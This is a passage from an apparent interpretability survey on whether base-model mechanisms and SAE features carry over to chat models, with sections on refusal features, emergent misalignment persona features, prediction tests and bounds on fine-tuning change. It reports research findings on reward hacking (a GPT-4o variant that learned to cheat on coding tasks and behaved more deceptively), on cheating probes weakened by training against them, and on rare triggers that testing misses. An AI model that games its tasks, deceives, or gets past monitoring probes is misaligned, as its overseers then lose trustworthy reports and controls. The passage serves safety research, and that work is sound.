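Galichin and colleagues argue that chat training mostly changes what triggers existing features, and they call this *feature drift*. They studied six pairs of base and chat models, at three layers of each. They applied the same base-trained SAEs to both models in a pair, so each feature had the same direction in both by construction. Reconstruction quality fell by only about 7–9% in total, mostly because the text changed.

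Even where the two models' activations differed most, the SAE captured something in the chat activation that the base activation lacked, so near-identical activations don't fully explain why it transfers so well. The researchers tested this on the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the chat and base activations.

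It did so largely with different features. Between 10% and 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each SAE used 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of them were the same.

This overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline for small changes. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on narrow tasks. After 2,000 examples of the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the activations at layer 22 had a cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals, but the lists of feature strengths had a similarity of only 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

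A likely reason is that activations share a large common component, while a feature switches on or off at a threshold. A cosine of 0.96 means that about 8% of the new activation's squared length lies outside the old direction, which may be enough to push many features across their thresholds. Many features can therefore change without much effect on what the model does. Testing whether the changed features matter requires an intervention.

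### Which features control refusal

Galichin and colleagues carried out such an intervention for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. In the base and chat models separately, they measured each feature's average strength at the last token before the reply, subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, and took the 64 features with the largest differences. Only 5 features were on both lists. Two random lists of 64 from the SAE's 65,536 features would share about 0.06 features on average, so the overlap is far greater than chance, but treating the base model's list as the chat model's would still be a mistake.

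They then combined the directions of the 64 features on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, and tested both reconstructions in the chat model.

| Test in the chat model | Features chosen from chat activations | Features chosen from base activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts after ablation | about 10% | about 70% |
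| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all replies to the harmful prompts were safe. Ablating the reconstruction from the chat list removed refusal about as effectively as ablating the refusal direction. The reconstruction from the base list had a much weaker effect in both tests.

The chat list's higher cosine similarity isn't surprising, because the researchers chose those features by comparing harmful and harmless prompts in the chat model, and the refusal direction comes from the same comparison. The ablation result is more informative. A cosine of 0.51 leaves 74% of the direction's squared length unexplained, yet the 64 features apparently captured most of the part that affects refusal.

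It is less clear that post-training caused the difference between the lists. The chat model received its prompts in the chat template and the base model received plain text, so both the weights and the prompt format differed, as in the comparisons of caving. Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as absent from base models, although base models refuse many harmful requests, especially when the prompt describes a polite assistant. With such a prompt, the base model's list might have looked more like the chat model's. They don't report how much two lists from the same model overlap when the prompts differ.

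Still, anyone reusing base-model findings in practice would face the same combination of changes. The SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations well, but this did not guarantee that its features kept their roles. The features that best distinguished harmful requests in the base model were mostly not the ones that controlled refusal in the chat model.

Galichin and colleagues go further and conclude that chat training recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. Their method is not well suited to showing this, because an SAE trained on the base model can describe chat activations only in terms of base features. Any new concept would appear as reconstruction error or as a mixture of base features. The crosscoder results do suggest that some concepts are specific to the chat model, but a crosscoder cannot distinguish these from base features that have drifted. The present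 evidence clearly shows that repurposing happens, at least for refusal in one small model, but it does not establish how many features are new.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

The best example of a base-trained SAE in safety work comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which examines what changes inside GPT-4o when narrow training on bad advice or insecure code causes emergent misalignment.

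The researchers ran post-trained GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test questions and measured how much the average strength of each SAE feature increased in the misaligned versions. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that increased most, limiting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent. They selected the 10 features that made the model most misaligned. Subtracting each of these 10 from the misaligned models reduced the bad behaviour.

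The most effective feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it is active on *jailbreaks* (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it produces replies in the style of a comic villain. The feature's label therefore fits both its inputs and its effects after post-training, which had not been shown for the base model's list of refusal features. The researchers checked this fit rather than inferring it from good reconstruction.

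Raising the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal actions but did not make it give more false answers. Raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase false answers. Researchers who make a claim about intervening on "the misalignment feature" would therefore have to specify which kind of misalignment they mean.

The toxic persona feature also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models among the fine-tuned versions in the main experiment. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had ranked the features by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. Their results from mixed training data are more convincing. The feature became clearly more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, while misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature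 was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but behaved more deceptively on others.

The warning does not cover all bad answers. Some models fine-tuned on human-written text gave misaligned and often incoherent replies while the feature was hardly active. The researchers think this is a different phenomenon, and they may be right, but a developer who relied on the feature alone would have missed it.

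Their experiments compare a chat model with a brief further fine-tune of it, not a base model with its chat version. They note that the two models' representations were therefore likely to be similar, and that comparing models after longer training may require tools such as crosscoders. They also knew which behaviour they were looking for. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the test questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone who had not yet seen the behaviour would have had to recognise them as dangerous.

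### Which claims a match supports

Researchers can use a matching direction to choose which feature to test in the chat model, but the match doesn't support even the claim that the feature is present there, since the chat model may no longer use that direction. A missing match is also weak evidence that the feature is absent, because most features found by one SAE have no match in another SAE trained on the same large model.

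To claim that a base model's feature plays the same role in a chat model, we need evidence that it has the same effect in both. Evidence that it responds to the same inputs can make a particular effect more likely. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model. They measured how strongly each vector's activation on an activity correlated with the model's preference for that activity, then steered the model with 35 of the vectors. The correlations predicted the effects of steering very well (r = 0.85), but the readings and effects came from the same model. In the refusal experiment, readings from the base model predicted effects in the chat model poorly.

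The persona experiments give initial support for an intervention claim because they limit incoherence and measure several kinds of misbehaviour separately. They provide less evidence about whether useful abilities remain intact.

Evidence that a feature responds to the same inputs in both models is most useful for monitoring, provided that researchers establish it on chat text. In one test, the persona feature's average activation over many tokens correctly indicated whether a whole model was misaligned. That result supports using the feature as an alarm during training, but it doesn't give an error rate for individual replies, which a developer would need before using the feature to block them.

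No method of matching features can support a claim that a model lacks a particular feature. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added SAEs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. A search for a deception feature in one SAE, or even in nine, could therefore miss one that another training run would have found. A list of features that appear only in the chat model could be incomplete for the same reason, and it can also leave out every base-model feature that post-training has given a new role.

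## Predicting the chat model's behaviour from the base-model mechanism

A more direct check than comparing heads, directions and features is to use the base-model mechanism to predict the chat model's behaviour and count how many predictions are correct. Even when those comparisons show a close match, a researcher may be unable to predict what the chat model will do on a new input.

### Designing a prediction test

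The researcher uses the mechanism to predict the chat model's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to find it, and writes the predictions down before running the model on those inputs. Without a written record, failed predictions are easy to excuse. For example, if certain attention heads are supposed to copy the letter the user suggests but the chat model keeps its own answer, the researcher can always say that another part of the model outweighed those heads.

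Some correct predictions are no evidence for the mechanism. Anyone who has seen chat models cave could predict that this one will sometimes switch to B when the user writes "I think the answer is B", and almost every explanation of caving implies the same. Bayes' rule shows why this matters. With $M$ for the mechanism, $R$ for a rival explanation and $E$ for the observed behaviour,

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid R)}.$$

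If the mechanism and the rival both make the behaviour 90% likely, the last factor is 1, and observing the behaviour changes nothing.

The test therefore needs inputs for which the explanations predict different behaviour. One alternative to letter-copying is that the model works out what the user believes and defers to it. If the user writes "I'm sure the answer isn't B", letter-copying would shift the model's answer towards B, while deference would shift it away. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the probability of a shift towards B is 0.7 under letter-copying and 0.1 under deference. Observing a shift towards B would then multiply the odds of letter-copying over deference by seven, and observing a shift away from B would divide them by three.

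The researcher also needs baselines, because even a prediction that separates two explanations might be one that someone could make without knowing the mechanism. Some baselines should use only behaviour, such as the chat model's confidence in its answer or the base model's response to the same prompt. Others should use internal features that nobody has shown to affect the answer, such as those read by an ordinary probe at the last token. If the base model's answers predict the chat model's caving with an AUC of 0.80 and the mechanism reaches 0.81, the mechanism adds almost nothing to the prediction.

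### Two rules that agree on ordinary inputs

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules give the same answer for every training string. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The other also requires proper nesting, so that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. All the models learned the training task almost perfectly, but on strings where the rules give different answers, such as "())(()", some models counted brackets, some checked nesting, and a few used only the first bracket.

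The researchers then examined attention on ordinary strings only. In some models, they found heads whose attention differs between positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones and all other positions. Models with such heads usually checked nesting on the new strings. Nobody could have predicted this from the models' answers to ordinary strings, because both rules give the same answers there.

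Yet many of these heads made models worse at checking nesting. Li and colleagues removed the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. As expected, this made models with one type of head worse at rejecting badly nested strings. Models with the other, much more common type got better at it. The presence of the common heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though they made it worse at doing so. A correct prediction can justify using a head as a warning sign, but strengthening the common heads to improve nesting checks would have had the opposite effect.

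The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had a large effect on the new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). So a small effect on ordinary prompts is poor evidence that the model doesn't need the component on unusual ones.

Li and colleagues could learn which heads go with which rule because they had hundreds of models to compare. A developer with one chat model, or a few from the same base, can't do this and has to predict behaviour from the mechanism inside a single model.

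### Predicting errors from a causal variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, made predictions of this kind, mainly for the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They predicted whether its answer to a new prompt would be right.

One of their tasks uses sentences like "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Anna decided to give a book to". The right continuation is the name that appears only once. According to earlier research, models solve this with an intermediate variable $V$, which records whether the answer is the first or the second of the two names. The researchers' main method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether the model's answer to a new prompt really came from $V$:

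1. Find the directions in the residual stream that hold $V$. The search takes the activations $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{source}}$ from two prompts and replaces only the part of the first that lies along a set of directions $Q$:

   $$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\,r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,r_{\text{source}}.$$

The method first adjusts $Q$ until swapping the part of the activation along $Q$ changes the output as the causal account predicts. It then collects prompts that the model is known to answer correctly, runs the new prompt, and saves the part of its activation along $Q$. Finally, it inserts that part into runs on $k$ of the collected prompts and counts how many give the answer that the causal account implies.

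Suppose the model answers a new prompt with the second name. If $V$ produced that answer, inserting its value from this prompt into other prompts should make the model choose the second name there too. If this happens in 19 of 20 runs, the score is 0.95, and the answer to the new prompt is probably right. If it happens in only 10, something other than $V$ probably produced the answer, and it is more likely to be wrong.

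*Value probing* takes less compute because it doesn't need the $k$ extra runs. The researchers train a linear classifier to recognise the values of $V$ from the activations along $Q$, again using only prompts that the model answers correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the classifier's probability for the most likely value. This score is low when the activation lies between the usual values.

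The other tasks were deciding whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In the Harry Potter task, an answer counted as right if it obeyed the instruction.

On prompts like those used to find the variables, counterfactual simulation was often better than the model's confidence, but not always. Its AUC was 0.999 for names, compared with 0.935 for the best confidence score. On MMLU, confidence did slightly better (0.810 compared with 0.785). The researchers then changed details that should not matter to the task, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. These are six of the ten resulting tests:

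| Change to the prompts | Best confidence score | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 | 0.611 |
| Prices: different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 | 0.777 |
| Cities: different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 | 0.652 |
| MMLU: distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
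| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 | 0.846 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 | 0.649 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten. It also stayed accurate as the city task became harder, scoring 0.932 with worked examples about Vietnam, which hardly affected the model's accuracy, and 0.931 with examples about Suriname, which hurt it most. The best confidence score was about the same with the Vietnam examples, but confidence fell to 0.739 with the Suriname ones.

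This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can improve predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The advantage is weakest on the Harry Potter task, which matters most for safety because its variable concerns refusal. On that task, the model's confidence was the better predictor on longer passages, and counterfactual simulation's small lead on rephrased requests is within the variation between runs. The largest gains came on names and prices, where researchers know the model's procedure well, but they know much less about how models decide to refuse or give in to a user.

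A strong causal effect does not guarantee useful predictions. Huang and colleagues found that swapping certain variables in early layers controlled the output well, but those variables predicted errors poorly. They suggest the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which contestants use a model's internals to predict whether it will fail on most altered versions of an olympiad mathematics problem it has solved. In the organisers' first trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the prompt was right 58% of the time, not clearly better than guessing. A classifier using signals of confidence during the model's reasoning was right 69% of the time. Neither used a known causal variable, so these trials aren't evidence against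 Huang and colleagues' method, but they set a baseline that a mechanism would have to beat.

### Extending the test from base to chat

Huang and colleagues find the variable and make the predictions in the same model. To extend their method to caving, a researcher would find the variable for the user's suggested letter in the base model, then use it to predict when the chat model will cave.

To predict the chat model's behaviour from the base-model mechanism, the researcher needs a way to read the variable in the chat model, either by reusing the base model's directions or by searching for them again. Counterfactual simulation also requires a set of chat-model runs with the chat template in which the suggestion is known to have had its usual effect. The researcher then has to calibrate and score the predictions on the chat model's own replies, as with any other monitor.

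Two further comparisons would show what the base-model study contributed. The first would predict the chat model's answers from the base model's answers, using whichever prompt format predicts best, because the format can hide cue-following in a base model. The second would repeat the method with a variable found directly in the chat model, to measure how much accuracy the researcher loses by starting from the base model.

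A stricter version would run only the base model on each test prompt and use its internals to forecast the chat model's reply. Outside researchers could do this without the chat model's weights, as long as they could query the chat model enough to calibrate and score the forecasts. One possible input is the *causal robustness margin*, which *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) defines as the smallest internal intervention that changes an answer. Researchers could predict that post-training will mostly change the answers that have small margins in the base model. That would be a fair test of the idea, but the forecasts would still miss changes caused by a mechanism that post-training introduced.

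### Forecasting the circuit after fine-tuning

In *Beyond Static Interpretability* (August 2026), Chen, Zhu and Wang proposed a way to predict the fine-tuned model's circuit, rather than its behaviour, before fine-tuning. All three had worked on *Navigating by Old Maps*, which found that the circuit from before fine-tuning was a poor guide to which parts of the model to train.

They begin with a tiny trial fine-tune, which uses 1% of the training data for one pass at 1% of the normal learning rate. The change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, gives the direction in which they expect full fine-tuning to move the model. Let $E_a(\theta)$ be the estimated effect of component $a$ on the output when the weights are $\theta$, and let $S_a(\theta)$ be the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights. Their forecast is

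$$E_a(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) \approx E_a(\theta) + \tfrac12\big[S_a(\theta) + S_a(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big]\cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $K$ says how many times further the full fine-tune will go. The formula averages the rate of change at the start and at the estimated end, then multiplies it by the distance. If a component's effect is 0.2 now, and would grow by 0.01 per trial-sized step at the start and 0.03 at the end, its forecast effect after 20 steps is $0.2 + 0.02\times 20 = 0.6$ (invented numbers again). The researchers average the forecasts for ten values of $K$.

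They tested this on Mistral-7B by comparing the 50 components with the largest predicted effects to the 50 with the largest effects after full fine-tuning. The table gives the share that matched and the results of using the circuit from before fine-tuning or from the trial model.

| Task | Circuit before fine-tuning | Circuit after the trial | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing repeated text | 22% | 18% | 28% |
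| Choosing a pronoun for a name | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| Naming who receives an object | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Completing a Python description | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The forecast was better than the old circuit on every task, and a finer-grained version that ranked individual neurons gave similar results. But the forecast identified only 14 to 18 of the 50 most important components in the fine-tuned model, so a researcher who tested only the forecast components would miss about two thirds of them.

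Even these scores may be optimistic, because the researchers used the fully fine-tuned model to find the best range of $K$ for each task. Someone making a real forecast would not have that model yet. They also trained a probe to choose $K$ automatically, but they trained it using the overlap with the fully fine-tuned model.

The forecasts did help with training. When the researchers used them to decide how many trainable parameters to give each component, accuracy on arithmetic reached 100%, compared with 84% using the old circuit. But the trial model's circuit gave 99.6%, even though it matched the final circuit no better than the old one did in the four tasks above. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a forecast found the right components.

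All of these tasks had single-token answers. Chen, Zhu and Wang acknowledge that ordinary instruction training involves long replies, and that current methods cannot easily identify circuits for them. Predicting a chat model's circuit remains much harder, and someone without access to its post-training data could not run the experiment.

### An inherited circuit with new associations

A forecast can also be wrong about the behaviour even when it is right about the components. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a model specialised for computer security judge whether scripts are malicious. The paper treats the Instruct model as the base, but both are chat models made from the same pretrained Llama. Their shared circuit could therefore come from that pretrained model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of turning a base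 model into a chat model.

Patching showed that the two models use much the same circuit for this judgement, in which an early head feeds a group of heads in layer 12. The security model relied on a smaller group and had learned new associations between particular tokens and its verdict. It scored better on ordinary test examples but misjudged some scripts that were written differently and did the same thing, while the Llama model got all of those right. It would have been wrong to predict from the shared circuit that the models would behave alike, and testing on more ordinary examples would not have revealed the mistake.

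Fetterman also proposes a check that needs only ordinary examples. It removes the information in the important tokens from both models' inputs and compares how their verdicts change. In one group of scripts, the two models' verdicts changed in opposite directions, and the security model was unreliable on that group. But the security model also failed on scripts from groups where the check had found no such difference. The check is useful for deciding what to test first, but finding no difference is little evidence that the model is safe.

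### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose a developer tests a chat model on 300 prompts and it never shows the dangerous behaviour. If it fails on a share $p$ of such prompts, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

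If there are no failures in 300 trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ trials without a failure, the upper bound is approximately $3/n$, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Prompts can easily fail to be independent. If the 300 prompts are ten rewordings of each of 30 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the developer has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

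The bound also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose that 5% of the requests in actual use are of a kind missing from the test. The test says nothing about these, so the failure rate over all requests could be as high as

$$0.95\times 0.01 + 0.05\times 1 \approx 6\%.$$

Even a representative sample can miss rare triggers. If one request in 10,000 contains a trigger that always makes the model fail, a random test of 300 requests has a 97% chance of missing it. People trying to make the model fail will not choose their requests at random, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often they will succeed.

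A mechanism can help developers choose better tests. If a variable from the base model is thought to drive the behaviour, the developer can test prompts on which that variable has unusual or extreme values. This could expose failures that random sampling would almost never find. If the tests find no failures, the resulting bound on the failure rate covers only the kind of prompts the developer selected.

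### Monitoring and absence

A prediction test is the main support for a monitoring claim because it measures how often the readings are right about the chat model's behaviour. The feature being read does not have to cause that behaviour, but it is still worth checking whether it does, because Huang and colleagues' results suggest that causal variables often remain reliable when the prompts change.

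Correct predictions, however many, give only weak support to a claim that a mechanism is absent. For example, the bracket models that used only the first bracket did so on the new strings but not on ordinary ones, where they were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that this rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on ordinary strings. A test on ordinary strings would have found no sign of the rule, no matter how many it included.

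## Limits on how much fine-tuning can have changed

All the evidence so far comes from running models on particular prompts. An argument that seems to avoid this limitation is that fine-tuning changed the base model only slightly, so the mechanism must still work. The argument is valid only if we know how much the model can change before the mechanism stops working. Researchers can measure the change in weights, activations or outputs, and for each measure a theorem provides a guarantee if the change is small enough. These theorems are hard to apply because the change has to be very small.

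### Distance between weights

A function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. Treat the weights as the input, and let $f(x;W)$ be the logits that a model with weights $W$ gives on prompt $x$. With $W_0$ for the base model and $W^*$ for the chat model,

$$\|f(x;W^*) - f(x;W_0)\| \le L\,\|W^*-W_0\|_F .$$

The norm on the right, the *Frobenius norm*, is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If it is at most $\varepsilon$, no logit can move by more than $L\varepsilon$. Suppose $L\varepsilon$ is 1 and the correct answer's logit is 4 higher than that of the user's suggestion in the base model. Each logit can move by at most 1, so the correct answer still leads by at least 2 in the chat model. This holds for every prompt on which the correct answer has that lead in the base model, including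 prompts that nobody has tried.

$L$ is enormous for any realistic model. A change in the first layer passes through all the later ones, and each can enlarge it. If 32 layers can each double a difference, the worst case is a factor of $2^{32}$, or about 4 billion, even if most layers barely enlarge differences on ordinary text. Finding the smallest valid constant is computationally hard, so researchers usually multiply bounds for the separate components.

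In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz constant small by limiting the weight matrices throughout training. Their bounds concern changes to the input rather than the weights, but the two are closely related because the effect of changing an early layer depends on how strongly later layers react to their input. A 145-million-parameter transformer with a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy on web text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to $10^{264}$. Even getting a finite bound required a modified architecture, since standard self-attention has no finite constant that covers all inputs.

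A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to rule anything out, but it describes a worst case, and the model stayed far from it on the text tested. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

### Certificates for a fine-tune

An outsider has to know how far the weights moved to use any bound on them, but many developers keep their weights private. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, April 2026) proposes a cryptographic solution. The developer publishes *commitments* to the old and new weights, which fix both sets without revealing them, and a short proof that the difference between them is within a stated limit. The limit can apply to the Frobenius norm of the change, its rank, or the number of weights that changed. A rank limit suits LoRA because the matrices it adds have low rank by design.

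To bound the norm of the weight changes, the method gives each change a random sign and adds them up. If the norm is small, the sum is almost always small. The developer proves that 40 such sums are all below a threshold, without disclosing the sums.

The system was tested on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 8. The proof took up 1.7 MB, compared with 216 MB for the weight changes themselves. Producing it took about six minutes and checking it about 10 milliseconds. With the limit tightened to rank 4, the check rejected every attention matrix.

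The norm certificate, the one a Lipschitz bound needs, looks less secure because its test results don't match the settings given in the paper. In a separate test, the check rejected 498 of 500 updates whose norm was 1.5 times the limit $\varepsilon$. With the paper's settings, the threshold is about $4.4\varepsilon$, and each sum for such an update has a standard deviation of $1.5\varepsilon$. A sum should therefore exceed the threshold only about 0.3% of the time, and a check using 40 sums should reject roughly one such update in eight. The prototype may use a stricter threshold than the paper gives, but an auditor would need to find out before relying on the certified $\varepsilon$.

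Shang and colleagues state that their certificates constrain the parameters and not the model's behaviour. They call the bound $L\varepsilon$ potentially conservative, and the constants above make it very conservative. A certificate can confirm a developer's claim to have made a small LoRA update.

Even a true claim of that kind is little comfort, because a change to very few parameters can have a large effect. Sehanobish and Lovering (2026), in *Not How Many, But Which*, used reinforcement learning to train 10,000 entries of a LoRA adapter, about 0.05% of its parameters, on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model of Qwen2.5. When they chose the entries by their gradients, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 9.5% to 64.2%, slightly above the result for the whole adapter. With 10,000 random entries it reached only 9.8%. A certificate that counted trained entries would have been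 identical in the two cases. (Each entry changes a whole row of the weight matrix it is attached to, so the number of changed weights in the model itself is much larger.)

### Distance between activations

Bounds on activations are much easier to work with, at least for a probe. Let a probe compute $w^\top h + b$ and raise an alarm if the result is positive. Its *margin* on an input is the distance from the activation to the boundary between the two readings:

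$$m = \frac{|w^\top h + b|}{\|w\|}.$$

Suppose post-training moves the activation from $h$ to $h'$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probe's score changes by

$$|w^\top h' - w^\top h| \le \|w\|\,\|h'-h\| .$$

The reading can flip only if the score changes by at least $\|w\|m$, which cannot happen if the activation moves by less than the margin $m$.

Studies usually report cosine similarities instead of distances. If both activations have norm $r$ and their cosine similarity is $c$, then

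$$\|h'-h\| = r\sqrt{2(1-c)} .$$

Take a norm of 100 and a cosine of 0.96, which is what Chopra measured at one layer after a narrow fine-tune. The activation has then moved by $100\sqrt{0.08}\approx 28$. If the probe's margin is 5 (the norm and margin are invented), the theorem guarantees nothing. For a guarantee, the cosine would have to satisfy

$$100\sqrt{2(1-c)} < 5 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c > 0.99875,$$

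or about 0.999. Some fine-tuning does stay within this limit. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos left out of his study had cosines of at least 0.9998, which corresponds to a movement of 2.

The guarantee is so demanding because it covers the case where all the movement is along the probe's direction. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a movement of 28 in a random direction typically has a component of only $28/\sqrt{4096}\approx 0.44$ along any given vector. This helps explain why probes can keep working after rotations of 30°, but training does not move activations in random directions. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained language models to avoid cheating on tasks, using a probe for cheating as part of the training signal. When the training gradient could flow through the probe's score, the original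 probe became substantially worse at detecting cheating, although a refitted linear probe could still detect it. Without that gradient, the original probe remained largely reliable. The worst case is therefore realistic if the developer has trained against the probe.

Anyone who can run the chat model can measure the probe's output directly, so the bound saves work only if it covers inputs that nobody has run. An average cosine similarity over a thousand prompts does not limit how far the activations move on the next one. A bound for all inputs has to be derived from the weights, which again requires the Lipschitz constant, but only for the layers below the probe. The bound could therefore be much tighter for a probe in an early layer than for the whole model.

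Even then, the guarantee covers the reading and not the behaviour, so it cannot rule out a bypass.

### Divergence between outputs

Comparing outputs avoids that problem, because the outputs are the behaviour. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the chat model gives the complete reply $y$ to a prompt, and let $Q(y)$ be the base model's probability for the same reply. The KL divergence of chat from base is

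$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

in units called *nats* when the logarithm is natural. Now pick any set $A$ of replies, such as those that help with a dangerous request. Let $a$ be the chat model's probability of giving a reply in $A$ and $b$ the base model's. Splitting the sum into replies inside and outside $A$ gives

$$D(P\|Q) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} + a\,D_{\text{in}} + (1-a)\,D_{\text{out}} .$$

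Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the divergence between the two models' distributions over the replies in $A$, and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the same for the other replies. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves a lower bound:

$$D(P\|Q) \ge a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

*ThinkSafe* (2026) uses this decomposition in its own derivation, and *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the inequality to a language model and the reference model it started from. The inequality is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which implies that recording only whether a reply is in $A$ cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

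Suppose the base model gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 responses, and the divergence is 1 nat per response. With $b = 0.0001$, the two sides are equal at $a \approx 0.1555$:

$$0.1555\ln 1555 + 0.8445\ln\frac{0.8445}{0.9999} \approx 1.143 - 0.143 = 1.$$

The chat model could therefore give the dangerous reply about 16% of the time. The divergence alone cannot justify a lower figure, because a chat model that made each dangerous reply 1,555 times as likely, and scaled down all other replies by a common factor, would be exactly 1 nat from the base model. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) gives a looser bound that doesn't require solving an equation, $a \le tb + D/\ln t$ for any $t>1$, which is about 20.5% at $t=300$.

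The table shows how far the same event can rise for other divergences.

| Divergence per response | Highest possible rate in the chat model |
|---|---|
| 0.001 nats | 0.08% |
| 0.01 nats | 0.4% |
| 0.1 nats | 2.3% |
| 1 nat | 16% |
| 5 nats | 62% |
| 9.2 nats | 100% |

Ensuring that the event's probability stays below one in 1,000 would require a divergence of no more than 0.0014 nats. This limit is severe because divergence adds up over a reply. By the chain rule, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states in its general form, the divergence for a whole reply is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, with expectations taken over text that the chat model writes. An average of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens, enough to turn a one-in-10,000 event into a certainty.

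Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the dangerous reply certain, and the chat model is otherwise identical to the base model. The divergence is 9.2 nats on requests with the trigger and zero on the rest, so the average is only 0.0009 nats. The bound still holds for the average rate of dangerous replies, but it does not reveal the trigger. *ThinkSafe* also warns that its theory does not show that a model's behaviour stays the same on a different distribution of prompts.

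Developers often limit KL divergence during preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, but they usually measure it from the checkpoint at the start of that stage, which has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Adding up the limits for each stage does not give a bound for the whole of post-training because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, does not obey the triangle inequality. The result also depends on whether the input is plain text or uses the chat template, as it did for caving.

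The order of the two models in the divergence also matters. A limit on the divergence of base from chat, $D(Q\|P)$, prevents the base model's behaviours from disappearing entirely. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) argues more generally that a model close to its reference in this sense cannot remove all probability from the reference's bad outputs. If the base model caves on 20% of questions and this divergence is 1 nat, the chat model must still cave on at least 0.055%, or about one question in 1,800. That would refute a claim that the chat model never caves, but it would still allow a very large improvement.

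### When the size of a change and its importance come apart

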